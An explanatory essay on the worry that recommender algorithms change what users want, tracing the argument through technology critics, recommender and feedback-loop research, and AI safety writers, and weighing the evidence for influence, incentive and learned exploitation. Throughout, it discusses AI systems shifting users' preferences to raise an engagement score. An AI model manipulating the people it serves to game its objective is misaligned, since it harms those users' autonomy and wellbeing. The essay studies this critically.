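# How technology critics, recommender and fairness researchers, and AI safety writers each came to worry that algorithms change what users want

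## What it means for a recommender to change its users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user. Recommenders order social media feeds, the home pages of streaming services and the listings of online shops, and most work by predicting how a given person will respond to a given item. Several groups of critics and researchers have warned that a system scored on how well it predicts or pleases its users can raise its score either by choosing better items for them or by changing them so that they are easier to predict or please.

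That argument combines several claims. Some are close to certain, but one is extremely hard to establish, and telling them apart takes a little knowledge of how recommenders work.

### How a recommender works

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence that many modern platforms follow. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, usually based on a prediction of how the user will respond. The top items go into the feed, often after a final reshuffle that keeps one topic or source from filling it. The platform records whether the user watches, taps or scrolls past, and uses these records to train the next version of the model.

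X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code to show the ranking step in detail. X (2026) describes a model that predicts, for every candidate post, the probability that the viewer will like it, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The company released the weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a like counts 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234. It adds that the weight for a report has to be large because a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

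Suppose the model gives a pleasant post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.002% chance of a report. Counting only those three terms, its score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.00002, or about 0.095. A more provocative post has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so its score is about 0.197. The provocative post ranks higher, even though it is less than half as likely to be liked and five times as likely to be reported.

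Likes, replies, watch time and return visits are forms of engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, write that platforms look at what users do to learn what they want, but the two can differ. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give the examples of someone who replies out of anger and someone who watches addictive videos out of temptation. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users in which the platform's algorithm was more likely to amplify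 posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. This gap between engagement and what users want would be a fault in the proxy even if no user ever changed.

An optimizer is any process that selects actions or models because they score higher on a stated measure. The ranking step is an optimizer, and so is the training procedure that adjusts the ranking model. The company is also one when its engineers try two versions on different users and keep the one that scores higher.

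Optimizers differ in how far into the future their score extends. A myopic system chooses each action for its immediate score and ignores effects on later scores. X's formula is mostly myopic in form, since nearly every term concerns the viewer's response to the post at hand. A long-horizon system learns to raise its total score over many interactions, usually through reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error using the rewards that follow its actions. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test of a long-horizon system against a myopic one among 40 million users of a video platform, though the longer horizon was still a single session. Users of the long-horizon version watched 8.85% more videos, and watches of ten seconds or more rose by 15.81%. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest's engineers ran experiments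 for three to four weeks and judged them partly by how many people came back each day, week and month. So people may choose which model to keep based on its longer-term effects, even when the model itself is myopic.

### Learning, informing and changing

Suppose a woman mostly watches cooking videos. One evening the recommender offers her a video from a woodworking channel, and a month later half of what she watches is woodworking. At least three things could explain the change.

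A user who starts watching recommended woodworking videos may have liked woodworking all along and watched it elsewhere. The system had no record of this, recommended a video, and revised its estimate of her preferences when she watched it to the end. It learned a preference she already had, and only its estimate changed. Alternatively, she may never have heard of the channel, though it suits tastes she has had for years. The recommendation gave her a better idea of what would satisfy those tastes without changing them. Or she may have had no particular interest in woodworking until a month of watching it gave her one, and cooking now bores her. This third case is a preference shift, a change in what she wants.

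*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u<sub>t</sub>* and an item as another list *x*, with one number for each feature. In this model, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to the user. When the system learns about a user, its estimate of *u<sub>t</sub>* changes. When it informs the user, the user's beliefs about *x* change. Only a preference shift changes *u<sub>t</sub>* itself. The practical test is to imagine the woman before and after the month with exactly the same information about both channels. If the two versions of her would still choose differently, her preferences have shifted.

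A narrowing range of videos is weak evidence that a user's preferences have changed, because learning about items can narrow her choices even when her tastes stay the same. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users with fixed tastes who don't know in advance how much they will enjoy an item, but who learn about similar items by trying one. In a small example, a user expects a value of 0 from each of four items, then tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. With a correlation of one half between neighbouring items, she now expects 0.25 from its two neighbours and 0.125 from the item further off, so she picks a neighbour next. As this repeats, her viewing narrows, even without a recommender. In the simulations, adding a recommender makes each user's consumption more varied but makes different users' consumption more alike.

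A change in users' behaviour is not a problem in itself. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) points out that a recommendation has no value to a user unless it leads to a different choice.

A platform's logs look much the same whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, observe that these possibilities are difficult to tell apart once a system keeps retraining on its users' responses. Retraining alone can produce lasting effects that look like changes in users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a temporary boost to one kind of video and finds its lasting effect in the recommender. The system trained on users' responses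 during the boost, and this changed later feeds.

Real cases will also be mixed. Ashton and Franklin concede that "preference" is a vague word that researchers stretch to cover moods and beliefs. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), an earlier paper they wrote with two colleagues, stresses that behaviour and preference cause each other. The woman who first watched woodworking because someone told her about it may come to love it because she watched it, and she may be glad of the change. Some people want their tastes to develop. A preference shift becomes preference manipulation only when the system causes it because doing so raises the system's score, and in a way the user would have reason to object to.

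### Three claims

With those distinctions in hand, the worry about recommenders separates into three claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. *Influence.* Users' preferences change because of what the recommender shows them.
2. *Incentive.* Some of those changes would raise the system's score.
3. *Learned exploitation.* A deployed system has learned to produce such changes because they raise its score.

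*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a diagram to distinguish influencing a user's opinion from having an incentive to control it. One arrow runs from the posts a system selects to the user's opinion, a second from opinion to clicks, and a third directly from posts to clicks. The system can influence opinion if the first arrow is present, but it has an incentive to control opinion only if the second is present too, so that it can affect its score through what the user thinks. The test is how often the user would click on the usual post if a different post had already shaped her opinion. If that rate differs from her ordinary click rate, the system can affect its score through her opinion. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) concludes that designers can do little to stop content from affecting opinion, but can change the objective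 so that the system is no longer rewarded for altering it.

The system's choice of video can depend on its time horizon. Suppose the cooking video has a 50% chance of a watch tonight and leaves the woman's tastes alone, so that tomorrow's best video also has a 50% chance. The woodworking video has only a 40% chance tonight, but showing it shifts her tastes enough that tomorrow's best video has a 70% chance. A myopic system, which counts only tonight, shows the cooking video. A system that counts both evenings expects 1.0 watches from cooking and 1.1 from woodworking, which comes out ahead only because it changes her tastes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such differences might exist outside toy examples because a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and because strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones.

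A recommender can influence its users without having an incentive to do so. In a simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), even a policy that picked topics at random, and so had no incentive to change users, caused some drift in their preferences. Carroll and colleagues found in their own simulation that a myopic recommender pushed preferences towards the same point as a long-horizon one, but less strongly. A recommender can also have an incentive to change users and never learn to act on it. The gain from shifting someone's tastes may be too small and too slow to arrive for training to distinguish it from noise, particularly while predicting existing tastes better offers easier gains.

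The three claims call for different evidence. To establish influence, researchers would randomly assign real users to different feeds and see whether their preferences diverge. They would need a measure of preference other than clicks, since the dispute is about clicks. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, insist on measuring what people think separately from what they do. Researchers would also need a baseline, because people's tastes change anyway. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under a reference policy, so the result depends heavily on which reference policy is chosen.

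A proof or simulation can show that a recommender would score higher on its objective by shifting users' preferences, but only under an assumed model of how users respond. Whether the same incentive exists on a particular platform depends on how strongly the platform's content changes users' preferences and how much those changes raise the recommender's score.

A claim of learned exploitation needs something closer to evidence of purpose, which is hard to establish for software. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a workable substitute in *Discovering Agents*: a system directs its influence at an outcome only if it would have acted differently had its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it fails this test because it would have been the same size had the pipe been wider. They add that the test usually has to include the process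 that made the system. A trained model with its settings frozen does not adapt, but its training would have produced a different model in a different environment.

To apply the test to a recommender, researchers would, roughly, train one version in the ordinary way and a second on a score that excludes any benefit from changed preferences, then run both on comparable groups of real users. If the ordinary version shifts preferences in a direction that raises its score, and the second does not, then that benefit explains the shift. The experiment is demanding, and mostly only the platforms could run it. A rise in engagement is not enough to show that preferences changed. The 15.81% gain in *RecoMind*, for example, may have come from better guesses, within the session, about tastes the users already had. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice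 had "yet to be measured".

### Who makes the argument

Critics of persuasive technology hold that companies design products to capture attention and form habits, and that users' wants change to suit those products. Recommender researchers have studied the feedback loop in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from, and have asked how this loop affects users. Fairness researchers have shown how a prediction can change the person or population it is meant to describe. AI safety writers, of whom Stuart Russell is the best known, treat the recommender as an early case of a machine that pursues a badly chosen objective by changing part of the world, in this case the user's mind.

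Critics, researchers and safety writers have very different training, yet they give the same warning. How much their agreement should add to anyone's confidence, and in which of the three claims, depends on whether they reached the warning independently and whether they mean the same thing by it. They might have got the idea from one another or from a common source. They might also be making different claims, even if they would all say that the algorithm changes what people want. For example, a critic's good evidence that recommenders influence users gives little support to a safety writer's claim that recommenders learn to exploit them.

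## The critics of persuasive technology

Technology critics were making their version of the argument before social media feeds existed. In the mid-1990s, software companies were promising "agents", programs that would learn about a person by watching what she did and then act for her, for example by putting together a personal morning newspaper. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier called the idea "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation* (1995).

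### Lanier and Maes on software agents

Some of Lanier's complaints were practical. Advertisers would learn to bribe or hack agents. An agent's picture of someone's interests would be a cartoon, and it would reinforce itself. For example, the agent would file a reader curious about Balinese ritual under "travel" and soon offer her a travel game show. Lanier expected believers to answer that better agents would fix these problems. He was angrier that people would make themselves into lesser beings, which he thought would happen in five steps.

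1. A person defers to the program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous. Lanier thought people gave in to computers too easily anyway, and got the best results when they treated them as opponents.
2. She starts to think of the computer as being like a person, much as a child does with a teddy bear.
3. She then starts to think of herself as being like the computer. Lanier calls this "unavoidable psychological algebra" and doesn't argue for it further.
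4. A computer, unlike a teddy bear, embodies ideas about the world, and she limits herself to the categories it contains without noticing what she has lost. Lanier's example is music, which shrinks to whatever MIDI, a standard format for digital notes, can record.
5. An agent also contains a model of the person herself. She unconsciously keeps to behaviour that fits the model.

"You change yourself in order to make the agent look smart," Lanier writes. This process does not require an optimizer, because the user does all the adapting. A program with a fixed list of twenty interests, no score to maximize and no ability to learn could start it. Lanier even argues that an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in the psychology of the person using it. If the user can open and edit her profile, she is using a tool again and the harm stops. Giving the program a better objective would not help,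 because the harm can occur even when the program has no objective.

Lanier also saw why the change would be hard to detect. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. If judges start to fail, the machine may have become more like a person, but people may also have become more like machines, and Lanier saw no way to tell from the test which had happened. Similarly, when a recommender's predictions grow more accurate, the model may have improved or its users may have become simpler.

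Lanier's essay makes only one of the three claims, that of influence, and in an unusual form. The user changes because of what she believes about the program, not because of what it shows her. His evidence is his experience as a designer and his unkind observations of people using the Newton, Apple's early handheld computer. He describes owners contorting themselves to take down simple notes and favouring tasks that happened to fit a database. This is decent evidence that people adapt to a clumsy tool, but weak evidence that they come to want different things, because a Newton owner can put the device down and write as before. Lanier gives a better example in a shorter piece, *My Problem with Agents*, which points out that many people already arrange their lives to look good in the databases that calculate credit ratings, and asks readers to imagine the same pressure on their taste in literature,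 surgeons and blind dates. Still, people who look after their credit rating usually do so knowingly, to get a loan, whereas Lanier feared an adaptation that nobody would notice.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab disagreed with Lanier. She helped invent collaborative filtering, according to Masters of Scale's *What humans get and don't get from AI*, and co-founded Firefly, which sold it to websites. The technique recommends things that people with similar ratings have liked. Lanier thought agents were an excuse for lazy programming, and that the real work was building interfaces that let people find things for themselves. Maes told Wired in 1995, in an interview excerpted by Elon University, that the online world was becoming too complex for people to deal with and that better interfaces would not be enough.

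Maes (1998), in *Intelligence Augmentation*, compares a software agent to a travel agent, who does a job for you but not always exactly as you would have done it. Her example is a restaurant website. Maes likes brains and kidneys, which some Americans find disgusting, so the average diner's opinion would not help her. The software finds her "taste-mates" and uses only their ratings. This partly answers Lanier's complaint about cartoons, because a program that compares people's ratings needs no category such as "travel".

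Maes also conceded, borrowing from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, that every extension of ourselves is an amputation. People who own pocket calculators, she said, have lost the old tricks of mental arithmetic. She accepted that an agent that kept supplying the kind of news a reader liked would narrow the selection until the reader had "tunnel vision". Maes proposed that the agent should highlight articles in the full newspaper and remove none. This would keep the reader aware of what else was there, but it does little about deference, since she may come to read only the highlights. It also suits a newspaper better than a platform choosing among billions of items, which has to leave nearly all of them out.

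Her interviewer, John Brockman, objected that most agents would belong to companies with something to sell. Maes replied that a proposed technical standard would leave each person in control of their own profile. Brockman turned out to be more accurate, because on today's large platforms the company holds the records and chooses what the model optimizes. In 2025, Rogers found Maes as optimistic as ever about agents (*AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*).

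### Pariser and the "you loop"

By 2011 Google was personalizing its search results and Facebook its news feed. Eli Pariser, an online political organizer, noticed that links from his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook page, apparently because he clicked on them less often than on links from progressive friends. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he used the title phrase to mean the separate universe of information that personalization software creates for each person. The best-known part of the book is about what this software shows people, but one chapter, "The You Loop", is about how it changes them.

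Pariser describes personalization as working out who people are and what they like, giving them content that fits, then tuning the fit. He argues that this is flawed because media also shape identity, so these services may produce a good fit "by changing ... you". He calls the mechanism an identity cascade. For example, a reader might click a link about gardening. The system then shows her more about gardening, which keeps the subject on her mind and makes another click more likely. After the second click, she begins to explain her behaviour to herself. Because people dislike inconsistency between what they do and what they think they are like, she concludes that she must be the sort of person who loves gardening.

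The evidence comes from psychology. In 1982 the political scientist Shanto Iyengar reported an experiment in which groups of New Haven residents watched six days of television news, doctored so that each group saw different stories. Among those who saw extra coverage of pollution, the issue rose from fifth to second in a ranking of six problems. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and Goldstein, people judged whether each of sixty statements was true, then did the same with new lists two and four weeks later. They were far more likely to believe the statements that had appeared before. Both results support the idea that repeated exposure changes minds, but they concern beliefs about how serious a problem is or whether something is true, and in both an experimenter chose the material. Pariser relies on argument to extend them to personalized feeds and to what people want. He admits that the effect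 on identity was "still becoming clear", partly because most people in 2011 still spent more time with broadcast media.

One of Pariser's anecdotes, however, illustrates a feedback loop without a preference shift. A man looks up an old girlfriend, Sally, out of mild curiosity. Facebook treats this as a sign of interest and fills his feed with updates about her life, and he clicks on the photographs because they are there. Months later Sally is still prominent in his feed, but Pariser writes that he is "still mildly curious". His clicks have reinforced the system's mistake about him, but his preferences haven't changed.

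Pariser claims that algorithms influence users and, more tentatively, that companies have an incentive to let this happen. He says that the technology mostly can't distinguish compulsion from general interest, and that a company selling page views to advertisers might not care. He doesn't say that any system has learned to change people in order to raise its score. He comes closest when he discusses "persuasion profiling". Dean Eckles, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had found that some shoppers respond to expert endorsement and others to discounts, and that leaving out the pitches that put a given person off made marketing materials 30 to 40% more effective. A system that learns which pitches work on someone can influence her choices without changing her tastes.

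### Harris and the competition for attention

Tristan Harris had studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, where students learned how to build the psychology of persuasion into software. His slide presentation for colleagues at Google, *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention* (Harris, 2013), lists five weaknesses that products exploit. People misjudge how long something will take, so they may open a notification that someone has tagged them in a photo without expecting to spend the next twenty minutes on Facebook. Unpredictable rewards keep them checking for new messages, as a slot machine keeps gamblers pulling the lever. They fear missing something important. They act without thinking when nothing slows them down, and they give in to urges more readily under stress.

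In 2013 Harris complained that technology makes people act against their better judgment, not that it changes what they want. The complaint makes sense only if their better judgment is intact. He feared an arms race because companies that exploited people's weaknesses would beat those that didn't. He also thought Google was well placed to help because its business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. He later took a much harsher view of the company.

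In the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), Harris recalls that hundreds of colleagues were soon reading the slides at once, but that nothing happened afterwards. He left Google in 2016 to run a campaign called Time Well Spent. According to Deutsche Telekom, Mark Zuckerberg adopted the phrase as a design goal for Facebook in January 2018, and Apple and Google announced "digital wellbeing" features that May. Such features can help only people who want to use their phones less, which excludes anyone whose wants have already changed so that they don't wish to stop.

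### Tufekci and Chaslot on YouTube

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the stronger claim that tastes themselves change. *How the internet may be turning us all into radicals*, in Maclean's, reports that she had been looking up videos of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign rallies when YouTube began to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a new account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended left-wing conspiracy theories. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

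In a passage quoted in CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization*, Tufekci compares YouTube to a restaurant that keeps loading customers' plates with sugary, fatty food. "Over time, our tastes adjust", she writes, so the customers want still more of it. When the health department complains, the managers answer that they are only serving what people want.

In this analogy, the restaurant changes its customers' tastes and has an incentive to do so, because the new tastes are good for business. But it need not have learned to exploit that influence. It might serve sugar simply because its customers already like it, with their growing appetite a profitable side effect. A myopic recommender, which optimizes only for users' immediate responses, could likewise change their tastes just by showing them what they already like.

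Tufekci's test accounts are a small, informal audit of what YouTube recommended. They can't show that anyone's tastes changed, because test accounts have no tastes, and there were too few of them to show how often ordinary viewers received such videos. Tufekci knew the evidence was thin. In the New York Times' *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), she wrote that good data was hard to get because Google was reluctant to share it, and she offered the work of Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, as the "first inklings of confirmation".

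Chaslot (2019), in *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, says that he worked on the site's recommender in 2010 and 2011 and that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent there. He came to think this had unintended but predictable consequences. Center for Humane Technology's *Down the Rabbit Hole by Design* (2019) describes AlgoTransparency, a website he set up after leaving to expose patterns in YouTube's recommendations. Chaslot's account is good evidence of what the engineers were trying to maximize, and his audits add evidence about which videos the system promoted, but neither shows what viewers would have wanted without the recommendations.

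Google even disputed that it had an incentive to recommend low-quality content. TNW (2019) reports that, according to a company spokesperson, people in Google's own studies engaged more with quality content. Chaslot was more inclined to believe Zuckerberg, who had admitted that content close to breaking Facebook's rules was more engaging. Outsiders could do little to settle the question because the companies held the data.

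### Making people predictable

By 2019 Harris was leading the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit he had co-founded, and his argument had changed. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that June, he described two ways to take control of human behaviour. A company can build better AI to predict what will manipulate someone, or it can "simplify humans by making them more predictable and reactive". Harris said technology was doing both. The following year he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "machines profit by making human beings more and more predictable" (Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, 2020, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*).

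A recommender might do better if its users were more predictable. Suppose a woman wants cooking videos on half her evenings and woodworking on the other half, at random, and watches a video only if it suits her mood. A recommender that can't detect her mood succeeds half the time, whichever it offers. It could do better by learning to predict her mood from, say, the hour she logs on. Or she could come to want woodworking every evening, and then even a recommender that can't detect her mood would succeed every time by offering woodworking.

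But predictability alone doesn't benefit a platform. A user who has lost interest in the app is predictable, since she will ignore whatever it offers. The word "reactive" is therefore important in Harris's testimony, because a platform gains from a simpler user only if she also responds more. Whether the changes that make people easier to predict also make them watch more is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between platforms.

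A direct test would be to freeze one prediction model and check whether its predictions about the same people improved over the years. An updated model might predict better because it had improved, not because the people had changed, which is the same ambiguity as in Lanier's puzzle about the Turing test. People who didn't use the platform would serve as the baseline. Harris's testimony offers other kinds of evidence. He reports that YouTube offered anorexia videos to girls who had watched diet videos, and that it recommended the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones 15 billion times. He adds that high depressive symptoms among teenage girls rose 170% between 2010 and 2017. The YouTube examples concern what the system offered. The depression trend has many possible causes, and it measures distress, not preferences.

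Harris gave his best evidence a year later, in the interview with Wiblin. He cited Facebook's own research, leaked to the Wall Street Journal, which attributed 64% of the times people joined extremist groups to the company's recommendations. He also described a new mother who joined a group about homemade baby food and was then recommended anti-vaccine groups. Company data deserves more weight than a test account because it records what real people did. But the 64% figure measures how people found the groups, and doesn't show whether they already held such views or changed after they joined.

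The film *The Social Dilemma* brought the argument to a mass audience, with 38 million households watching in its first four weeks. In it, Lanier presents a different theory from the one in his 1995 essay. He says the product these companies sell is the gradual, slight change in how their users behave and think. Someone is therefore paying for the harm, which was not necessary in the essay's account. This fits the view of the business scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who also appears in the film, that the companies sell advertisers certainty. Lanier calls the companies "behavior modification empires" in an extract that Macmillan published from his book *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now*.

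The film also comes closest to claiming learned exploitation. Wiblin and his producer understand it to claim that algorithms try to change what people believe and enjoy so that it is easier to predict what will keep them on a site. Its evidence for this is mostly a dramatization in which three men in a control room play the algorithms and discuss how to "nudge" a teenage boy. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity* objects that the film's own experts explain that harm requires no ill intent and that AI makes choices very differently from people. Viewers could easily conclude from the dramatized scenes that the software had a plan, but that still needs to be proved.

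### The charge of moral panic

Critics of new media have a poor record. Socrates worried that writing would ruin people's memory, and later generations worried about bicycles and arcade games. Wiblin put this to Harris in 2020 and asked how anyone could tell a justified concern from a moral panic.

Harris agreed that claims both for and against new technologies deserve scepticism, but denied that the earlier critics had simply been wrong. He said television did leave people more isolated, as the political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone*, even if the catastrophe critics had predicted never came. He also thought the scale was new, with small design choices now reaching three billion people every day. He added that most technology executives he knew, who understood the products best, didn't let their own children use social media.

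Past panics are a reason to ask for evidence before believing a new one, but Harris is right that they can't show this one is mistaken. His evidence that the worry is justified is less convincing. The things executives forbid their children reflect what they fear, but that may be distraction or bullying rather than a change in what the children want. Harris also argues that YouTube would not have cut its recommendations of conspiracy theories, by 70 or 80% as he recalled, if there had been no problem. The cut suggests that the company had been recommending material it came to find embarrassing, but it is weak evidence that viewers' tastes had changed.

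Wiblin's harder objection was that people chose like-minded friends before Facebook existed, tabloids sold sensational stories for centuries, and television producers placed cliffhangers before the advertisements. The fair comparison is with what people would otherwise have read and watched, not with an ideal world of calm reflection. Harris's examples don't provide that comparison. He prefers to "zoom out", arguing that platforms alter their algorithms every few weeks while the incentive to capture attention stays the same. He may be right, but a constant incentive doesn't show how much people have changed.

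Harris has since turned mainly to AI. In March 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that people inside AI companies had called him and his co-founder Aza Raskin in January 2023 to warn of a dangerous leap in capabilities, and that the center had then changed course. He now describes social media as "a little baby AI" that only chose which posts people saw and in what order. He calls it misaligned, the AI safety term for a system whose goals conflict with what people want from it. In Stanford eCorner's *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech* (2017), he had already compared technology that extracts attention to runaway AI. In 2013 Harris had asked Google's designers to send fewer notifications, but removing even all of them would not fix the fault he describes in 2026, which is in the goal the software is designed to pursue.

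## Recommender researchers and the feedback loop

The people who built recommenders first noticed the systems' influence on users as a fault in the data. A recommender learns from ratings and clicks, and if its earlier recommendations swayed them, it is partly learning from its own output. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) worried that opinions influenced by recommendations might be less useful for making new recommendations.

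### Displayed predictions and users' ratings

Cosley and colleagues tested the idea on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their group at the University of Minnesota had built. In the first of three experiments, users re-rated films while seeing a "prediction" that sometimes differed from their earlier rating. In the second, they rated films for the first time. Some saw predictions that the researchers had skewed up or down, while a control group saw only the system's real predictions. The third experiment compared three rating scales.

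According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, people re-rating a film were generally consistent, but their ratings tended to shift towards a skewed prediction, sometimes enough to turn a negative rating positive or the reverse. Their ratings of new films leaned towards the prediction, whether or not it was skewed. Users also disliked inaccurate predictions, and Joseph Konstan, who co-led the research, concluded that a dishonest system would briefly gain influence, then lose its users' trust.

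Forgetting could explain part of this. Someone who saw a film years ago may not remember how much she liked it, and may take the system's predicted rating as a reminder. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people rated television programmes straight after watching them. Their ratings still moved towards the prediction they were shown, and the shift grew in proportion to how far that prediction had been distorted. The researchers concluded that the prediction works as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments towards it.

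A later review by the same group, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), reports an average effect of about 0.35 stars for each star the experimenters added to or subtracted from the prediction, on a five-star scale. The effect appeared with films, television programmes, songs and jokes. Because people spend no money when they rate something in a laboratory, the group also offered them songs and let them name a price of up to 99 cents. Adding a star to the predicted rating raised the amount people would pay by almost 20%, even after they had listened to a sample.

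A shift of 0.35 stars is enough to make the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose it predicts four stars for a programme that a woman would otherwise have given three. She gives it 3.35, so the system records an error of 0.65 stars instead of one, about a third too low. If it then predicts 3.35 and she rates the programme again, she gives about 3.12. The error shrinks each round, but an uninfluenced rating would have removed it at once. This fits the Minnesota group's conclusion that recommenders would take longer than people had expected to correct themselves.

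It is less clear that anyone's preferences changed. Paying more for a song is better evidence of a change than giving it a generous rating, but the experiments mostly measured people's reactions within minutes. Adomavicius and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied whether the effect lasts. They also found that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is, which suggests that some people treat the prediction as information about the programme's quality. Average ratings from other users biased people's opinions of jokes about as much as personalized predictions did, so the effect is not unique to algorithms.

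The most important limit of the anchoring experiments is that the researchers found no discernible bias when they showed a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings. Social media feeds and video queues mostly resemble that list, in that they show items without displaying predicted ratings. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a displayed number influences opinion, but they provide little evidence about whether a feed changes tastes through the items it selects.

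### Learning from its own recommendations

Clicks are easier to collect than ratings, and a recommender can distort them without changing anyone's opinions. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user knows about 98% of an item's value to them in advance. In each round, the recommender ranks the items and each user picks one they have not had before.

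Her choice depends partly on the ranking. She multiplies the value she expects from each item by *n*<sup>−0.8</sup>, where *n* is its position in the list, and takes the item with the highest result. If the top item is worth 0.3 to her and the second is worth 0.5, the second counts for only 0.5 × 2<sup>−0.8</sup>, or about 0.29, so she takes the first. The system records her choice and treats it as a sign of her taste the next time it trains.

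Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders, including one that ordered items at random and an "ideal" one that had access to every item's true value to each user. In one condition, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, then each recommender trained once and ran for 50 more. In the other, the recommenders started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. The researchers paired each user with the one the system rated most similar and measured how much their choices overlapped.

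When the recommenders were trained only once, paired users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one raised the overlap between paired users above what ideal recommendations would produce, and the overlap kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value also tended to overlap most with their partners. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that the feedback loop steers some people into poor choices. That may be right, but a system that misunderstands someone could also cause the low value and the high overlap separately.

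In Aridor and colleagues' simulation, too, users' behaviour converges although their tastes never change. Other papers blur the distinction between contaminated data and changed users. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), another simulation, reports that the loop shifts the "representation" of users' preferences, meaning the profile the system keeps, not the users' tastes. It also reports that the loop amplifies bias more for women, the smaller group in the data.

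### Models in which users change

By 2019 some researchers were treating changes in users as the problem. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Jiang, Chiappa and other DeepMind researchers, borrowed the term "filter bubble" from Pariser but used it only for the narrowing of what a system shows. It used "echo chamber" for the strengthening or weakening of a user's interest through repeated exposure, and analysed this separately from filter bubbles.

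In their model, a number *μ<sub>t</sub>* describes a user's interest in an item at time *t*. It is large and positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it, and it can change each time she sees the item. The loop is degenerate if her interests move arbitrarily far from where they started. The degeneracy is weak if the distance eventually exceeds any given limit but may shrink again afterward, and strong if the distance grows without limit and stays large.

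Suppose a system shows a user the same item forever. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy follows if there is some threshold above which her interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, no single step is too large and her interest rises on average by at least some fixed amount when it is very high, and falls likewise when it is very low. Under these conditions, even a recommender that picks items at random drives her interest to an extreme, only more slowly. The designer can control the speed or stop showing the item.

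To see what affects the speed, the researchers simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The more an item interested her, the more likely she was to click on it. A click moved her interest in the item by a small amount that differed between items, and ignoring the item moved it equally far the other way. Under every recommender except the random one, the recommendations and her strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

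A recommender given a user's exact interests drove them to extremes faster than two standard learning algorithms that had to estimate them. It showed her what she already liked, so she clicked, and her interest grew. A version that picked the items whose clicks raised interest most, regardless of her current interests, was the fastest of all and also collected the most clicks in the long run. Within this model, then, maximizing long-run clicks favors choosing items for their power to change the user.

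Exploration means deliberately showing items that the system doesn't expect to be best, in this case by adding random noise to the accurate recommender's rankings. A little noise sped up degeneration, because the user was shown by chance some items that could grow on her faster than her early favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

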